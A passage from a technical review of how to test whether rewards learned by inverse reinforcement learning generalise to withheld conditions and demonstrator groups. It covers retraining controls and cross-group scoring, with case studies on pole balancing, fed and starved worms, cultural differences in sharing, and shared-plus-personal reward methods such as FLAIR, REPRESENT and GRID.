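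TW-CRL labels its attempts by whether they succeeded, so it receives information about the true reward in the new condition. SASR, the second-best method, also learns from failures. The results show that this information is valuable, but they don't show how well a reward learned in one cell would work elsewhere. Freezing the reward after training on the first cell would test this.

The table compares what the six studies provided. "Practice" means that the policy could act in the new condition and receive the learned reward.

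| Study | What was new | What the method could use from the new condition |
|---|---|---|
| *BC-IRL* | Starting points and targets | Practice |
| Zakka and colleagues | Body | Practice |
| Glazer and colleagues | Task | Practice and the task's own reward |
| Freymuth and colleagues | Paths missed by the training policy | Demonstrations of every path |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues | Physics | Practice, and apparently the choice of penalty strength |
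| Li and colleagues | Goal locations | Practice, with success or failure after each attempt |

Methods compared in one study may receive different information. Glazer and colleagues included a method that learns the whole reward for each task, and gave it demonstrations of the test task. It still completed that task only 64% to 68% of the time. The common-sense method succeeded without those demonstrations, which makes its result more impressive, but it was given the task reward, which the other method had to learn.

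### Reward quality and training difficulty

The main objection to retraining tests is that a policy may fail because of its training, even if the reward is good. In the experiments on the plane, policies trained on AIRL's reward from the new starting points ended 0.53 from the goal after 5 million steps. After 15 million, they ended 0.08 away, the same distance as from the demonstrated starts. All the arms of the X meet at the centre, so the reward was highest close to the goal all along, but the agents needed a long time to find it. With the extra training, this reward transfers quite well.

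The policy's starting point can matter even more. For targets in the 25 cm cube, policies trained from scratch on AIRL's reward succeeded almost every time. For the same targets, AIRL's existing policy succeeded 74% of the time with no extra training, but only 5% of the time after the researchers continued training it on the same reward. They don't explain this result, and it might be due to a fault in the training.

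The usual control is to train a policy on the true reward with the same algorithm and amount of practice. If that policy also fails, the new condition is too hard for the algorithm, and we learn little from the test about the learned reward. If it succeeds, the learned reward is probably wrong, though it may only be slower to learn from.

The true reward isn't always the best one to train on, however. In XIRL's sweeping task, the true reward is the share of blocks in the zone, so an agent gets nothing until it pushes one in. XIRL's learned reward rises as the agent makes progress. Policies trained on it learned at least as fast as those trained on the true reward, with both familiar and withheld bodies. This doesn't make the learned reward more correct, but it does mean that when training is limited, the performance of a policy trained on the true reward is not an upper limit.

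The obstacle task shows the same problem. New policies trained on a reward for reaching the goal did not get closer to it, but those trained on BC-IRL's reward did. A hand-written reward for each reduction in distance to the goal worked better than both. If the reward for reaching the goal had been the only control, BC-IRL's reward would have seemed better than a perfect reward. When the true reward is this sparse, the control policy should be trained with an added reward for progress, or for much longer.

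Researchers can often tell whether the reward or the training caused a failure by measuring the total learned reward collected by a policy that does the task well in the new condition, such as one trained on the true reward. If it collects more than the failed policy, the learned reward ranks the two correctly and the training algorithm caused the failure. If the failed policy collects more, the learned reward is wrong, and further training is likely to make the behaviour worse.

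## When the held-out demonstrators may want something different

A cross-condition test assumes that the demonstrators in the withheld condition want at least some of the same things as those in training. If they don't, a low score doesn't show that the learned reward is wrong, because it may still describe the training demonstrators well. Researchers who doubt the assumption can test a weaker claim than the claim that one reward fits everyone.

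| Claim | What to withhold | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| All groups share one reward | A whole group | The frozen reward predicts the new group about as well as that group's own reward |
| Groups share part of a reward | A whole group, except for a few demonstrations | The frozen shared part plus a personal part fitted to those few predicts the rest better than a personal part alone |
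| A rule can adapt the reward to a new person | Whole people, except for a few demonstrations each | The adapted reward predicts the rest better than the unadapted one |
| Groups differ in a stable way | New people from every group, in a new task | Each group's reward predicts its own members better than another group's reward does |

### Scoring each group on every other

To see which claim is plausible, researchers can fit a separate reward to each group and score each reward on unseen demonstrations from every group. They can arrange the scores in a table with a row for each training group and a column for each test group. Scores are directly comparable within a column but need normalising before they are compared across columns.

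Rewards often transfer better in one direction than the other, for several possible reasons. Suppose groups A and B are drivers choosing between two routes. As before, (1, −1) means that the first route is five minutes quicker but has five more lights, and weights of (2, 0) describe drivers who care only about time. Except where noted in the table, both groups have these weights and face equal numbers of (1, 1) and (1, −1) choices. A normalised score of 0 is as good as guessing, and a score of 1 is as good as the test group's own reward.

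| Difference between the groups | Train on A, test on B | Train on B, test on A |
|---|---|---|
| A faced only (1, 1) choices | 0.50 | 1 |
| B is less consistent, with weights of (1, 0) | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| B cares only about lights, with weights of (0, 2) | −1.3 | −1.3 |

The drivers want different things only in the last row. When A faces only (1, 1) choices, the two features always vary together, so the reward fitted to A predicts half of B's choices no better than chance. When B is less consistent, the reward fitted to A gives overconfident predictions for B, which lowers the log-likelihood more than underconfidence does.

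Unequal scores are therefore a reason to check the groups' options and consistency before concluding that their preferences differ. Equal scores don't show whether preferences differ either. If A faced only (1, 1) choices and B only (1, −1), both scores would be 0 even though all the drivers cared only about time.

### Seven people and two poles

Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, produced part of such a table for seven people who moved the base of a pole to swing it up and keep it upright. After some practice, each person had 15 trials with a 73 cm pole and 15 with a 29 cm pole. A trial ended after three seconds of balance or 40 seconds in total. Some people never balanced the pole, and Uchibe and Doya used their failed attempts as demonstrations too.

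Uchibe and Doya divided each person's trajectories with each pole into training, validation and test sets. They trained a single set of neural networks on all the training data, with an extra input that identified the person and the pole. To score Subject 4's short-pole model on long-pole trials, for example, they set this input to "Subject 4, short pole" and calculated how probable the recorded movements were under the model.

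Uchibe and Doya report only two columns of what would be a 14-by-14 table, those for the long-pole trials of Subject 4 and Subject 7. In both, the model for the same person and pole fitted best. Subject 4's short-pole model fitted that person's long-pole trials poorly. Subject 7's short-pole model fitted that person's long-pole trials about as well as the long-pole model did, with no significant difference. The fitted rewards, plotted against the pole's angle and angular velocity, also differed between poles for Subject 4 but hardly at all for Subject 7. Uchibe and Doya suggest that Subject 4 used different rewards for the two poles and that Subject 7 used similar ones.

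Subject 4's result has at least two other possible explanations. One is that the two poles require different movements even if the goal is the same, and these scores measure how well a policy predicts movements. Subject 7's result counts against this, because changing the pole should have lowered that person's score too. The other explanation is skill, which is harder to rule out. Subject 7 performed best with both poles, while Subject 4 did poorly with the short one. Someone who can't control a pole spends much of each trial in positions they are trying to escape, and a reward function fitted to those trials may assign high values to those positions.

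Scoring Subject 4's long-pole model on the short-pole trials would help identify the cause, and so would the columns for the other five people. If everyone who struggled with the short pole showed the same pattern as Subject 4, skill would be the more likely cause.

The result for Subject 7 also needs a stricter test. The networks had already learned from Subject 7's other long-pole trials, and this could have influenced the short-pole model. A true cross-condition split would remove all of Subject 7's long-pole trials from training.

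### Fed and starved worms

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) used *C. elegans* worms as the demonstrators in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. They kept the worms at 20°C, either with or without food. They then put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end and had no food, and tracked them for an hour. Fed worms gathered near 20°C, and starved worms avoided it.

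For each group, the researchers estimated a value function, which gives the total future reward a worm can expect from its current state. The state consisted of the temperature and how fast it was changing for the worm. For fed worms, the function peaked at 20°C and depended on both quantities. For starved worms, it was lower at 20°C than at the surrounding temperatures and depended only on temperature.

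Yamaguchi and colleagues used cross-validation on nine equal parts of the recordings to help choose settings such as how smooth the function should be. This use of held-out data also showed that temperature and its rate of change together predicted fed worms' movements better than temperature alone. To compare fed and starved worms, they looked at the shapes of the two functions and did not score one group's function on the other group's movements.

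Such a cross-test would almost certainly give a low score, since one group approaches the temperature that the other avoids. But both groups may want the same thing, which is food. Fed worms have experienced 20°C with food and starved worms have experienced it without, so a worm looking for food would go to 20°C if it had been fed there and leave if it had been starved there. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that fed worms head for 20°C because they have learned to associate it with food. A reward based on temperature can't show whether the groups differ in what they want or in what they believe about food.

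Another of their experiments shows that a change in ability can look like a change in values. They genetically removed some worms' AFD neurons, which respond to changes in temperature. The fitted function for these worms no longer depended on the rate of temperature change and rose steadily towards colder temperatures. A researcher who didn't know about the missing neurons might conclude that these worms liked the cold.

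### Altruism in two cultural groups

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) learned one reward from 190 White participants in the United States and another from 110 Latino participants. Everyone played a cooking game next to a second player, who had to walk further to fetch onions. Participants could pass onions to the second player, but this left less time to make their own soup. They didn't know that the second player was a computer program.

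In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing. The reward learned from Latino participants placed a higher value on the other player having an onion.

The researchers then tested whether the two rewards generalised. In each of six new kitchen layouts, the ratio of the average reward for sharing an onion to the average reward for cooking was higher under the Latino-trained reward. They also built a donation game, in which an agent with a regular income repeatedly chooses whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. For this game, they replaced "the other agent has an onion" with "the other agent has the resource" by hand. The agent trained with the Latino reward donated more often.

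These tests show that the difference between the two rewards carries over to new settings, but not that the difference between people does. An agent that places more value on the other agent having money will tend to give more away. Oliveira and colleagues leave to future research whether Latino and White participants would differ in the donation game. They also mention a finding that Maasai men play a trust game differently when it is presented as a local gift-giving tradition, which suggests that generosity in one game may not predict generosity in another.

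The claim is about a difference between groups, so a better test would be to have new participants from both groups play the donation game and score both rewards on everyone. If the claim is right, each reward should predict its own group better than the other reward does. It would also help to include a reward fitted to all 300 participants, because behavior varies so much within each group that knowing someone's group may add very little to the predictions.

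The sharing may not reflect fixed preferences, either. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and a program helped a random half of them. Those it helped shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others' sharing hardly changed. If one minute of help can change people's behaviour, some of the original difference between the groups may come from what they expect of strangers.

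### Separating shared and personal rewards

People who do the same task in different ways may share only part of a reward. Three methods write the reward of person or strategy p as

R_p = R_shared + R_personal,p

and fit both parts together. The data alone can't determine the division, because adding any function to the shared part and subtracting it from every personal part leaves all the totals unchanged. Each method therefore favours explanations that put as much as possible into the shared part.

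The shared part of the learned reward captures what the training demonstrators have in common, which may not extend to anyone else. If every driver in the training set works in the same district, the shared part will probably include a preference for driving towards that district. To detect this, researchers need to withhold all demonstrations from one person or strategy, freeze the shared part, and check whether it still helps on the withheld demonstrations.

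*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) introduced FLAIR, which learns from demonstrators who arrive one at a time. FLAIR first tries to reproduce each new demonstration with a weighted average of its existing policies' actions. If the result isn't close enough, it learns a new strategy and keeps whichever of the two fits better. It then updates the shared and personal rewards, with a penalty on large personal rewards.

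Chen and colleagues tested the shared reward on 10,000 simulated trajectories. Its correlation with the true task reward was 0.95 for balancing a pendulum, 0.61 for landing a spacecraft and 0.58 for a two-legged walker. The trajectories came from the same kind of training process as the demonstrations, so this test is closer to a mixed split than to a cross-condition one. The main experiments don't test whether the shared reward applies to a strategy it wasn't learned from, which would require leaving out one strategy while learning the reward and measuring the correlation on that strategy's trajectories.

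The FLAIR paper tests its adaptation rule on new people. A robot arm learned four table-tennis strokes from one person, and 28 others each demonstrated their preferred stroke five times. The participants then watched and rated the robot's imitations. FLAIR's best mixtures of the four strokes received average scores of 66.9 for performing the task and 96.6 for matching the person's preference, compared with 56.6 and 90.0 for policies learned from scratch. This is good evidence that FLAIR can adapt to new players, but it isn't direct evidence about the shared reward, because the mixtures combine policies.

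*Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) presents REPRESENT, which also allows for demonstrators with limited skill. For each strategy, REPRESENT learns an initial policy and reward, adds increasing amounts of noise to the policy's actions, and estimates how performance declines. It then fits the shared and personal rewards to these estimates. Because the noisy attempts indicate what makes behaviour worse, the reward can favour behaviour better than any demonstration.

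Xue and colleagues tested REPRESENT with two labelled strategies in each of three simulated tasks. The shared reward's correlation with the true reward was between 0.93 and 1.00. However, the complete rewards for the individual strategies, which include the personal parts, correlated with the true reward about as strongly. The correlations therefore show that REPRESENT learned the task, but not that it separated the task from personal style.

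The retraining results also cast some doubt on the separation of task from style. If the shared part contained the task and the personal parts only style, a policy trained on the shared part alone should earn the most true reward. In a hopping task, that policy earned 1,692, while policies trained on the two complete rewards earned 1,316 and 2,893. In a running task, it earned 3,540, less than the 3,930 and 3,861 earned by the other two. Xue and colleagues also ran the running task with three strategies, but used all three in training. Learning the shared part from two strategies and testing it on the third would have been a natural cross-condition test.

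Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, came closer to such a test with GRID, a method that separates each agent's reward values into shared and personal parts. Those values must come from a simulator or an earlier IRL step. In a simulated four-lane motorway, three agents shared the goal of driving fast without crashing, but each preferred a different lane, and no agent in training preferred the fourth.

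Chang and colleagues trained a policy on the shared reward, then trained it further with a reward for using the fourth lane but none for speed or safety. The resulting policy scored 34.9 on the true shared reward, compared with 29.9 for a policy that had started from behaviour cloning. But a policy that had first learned to prefer a different lane scored 34.0, and the standard errors were 1.0 and 1.6. Starting from the shared reward was therefore not clearly better than starting from one agent's complete reward.

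This experiment withholds a preference, but it tests how well a policy can be retrained. To test instead whether the shared reward describes a new driver, researchers could freeze that reward, fit only a personal part to a few demonstrations by a driver who prefers the fourth lane, and predict that driver's other demonstrations. They could then compare these predictions with those from a personal part fitted without the shared reward.

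### Skill, beliefs and options

When a reward does badly on a new group, researchers can check for other causes before concluding that the group wants something different. To test for a difference in skill, they can compare attempts of similar quality or ask for judgements that require no skill. For example, Subject 4 could watch recordings of short-pole attempts and say which were better. To test for a difference in beliefs, they can give everyone the same information.

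If the groups had different options, researchers can score the reward only on choices that both groups faced. If the physics differed, as with the two poles, they can use the short-pole reward to retrain a policy in a simulation of the long pole, then score that policy on the long-pole trials. This would remove the effect of applying a short-pole policy to the long pole.

A sceptic might reply that these checks can never be complete, because a flexible enough model of the demonstrators can explain any difference without changing the reward. Suppose one group of drivers seems to have weights of (2, 0) on time and traffic lights, and another seems to have (0, 2). All of them could instead have weights of (2, 2), with one group noticing only time and the other only traffic lights. Both accounts predict the same choices, so no split of the recordings can distinguish them.

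Flexibility can also hide a shared reward. Chang and colleagues tested GRID on three artificial rewards, each the sum of the same cosine wave and a different straight line. In one version, they made the personal network as large as the shared one and removed the term that favours the shared part. The shared part became zero everywhere, and the personal parts reproduced the three rewards completely, including the cosine wave.

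A good fit alone can't show whether a reward is shared, but researchers can make the test stricter by limiting how the model can vary between groups. For example, they might multiply the rewards by one positive number per group, which represents how consistently that group chooses the higher-reward option, and estimate that number from a separate task. No positive multiplier turns rewards of (2, 0) into (0, 2), so the model could fail if the groups wanted different things, and a good fit would be some evidence that they share a reward.

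They can also run an experiment in which a map shows drivers where the traffic lights are. Drivers who hadn't noticed the lights should start avoiding them, while those who don't care about them should keep to the same routes. The result matters to a navigation service that already knows where the lights are, because it should take the first kind of driver around them even though none of that driver's past routes avoided them.
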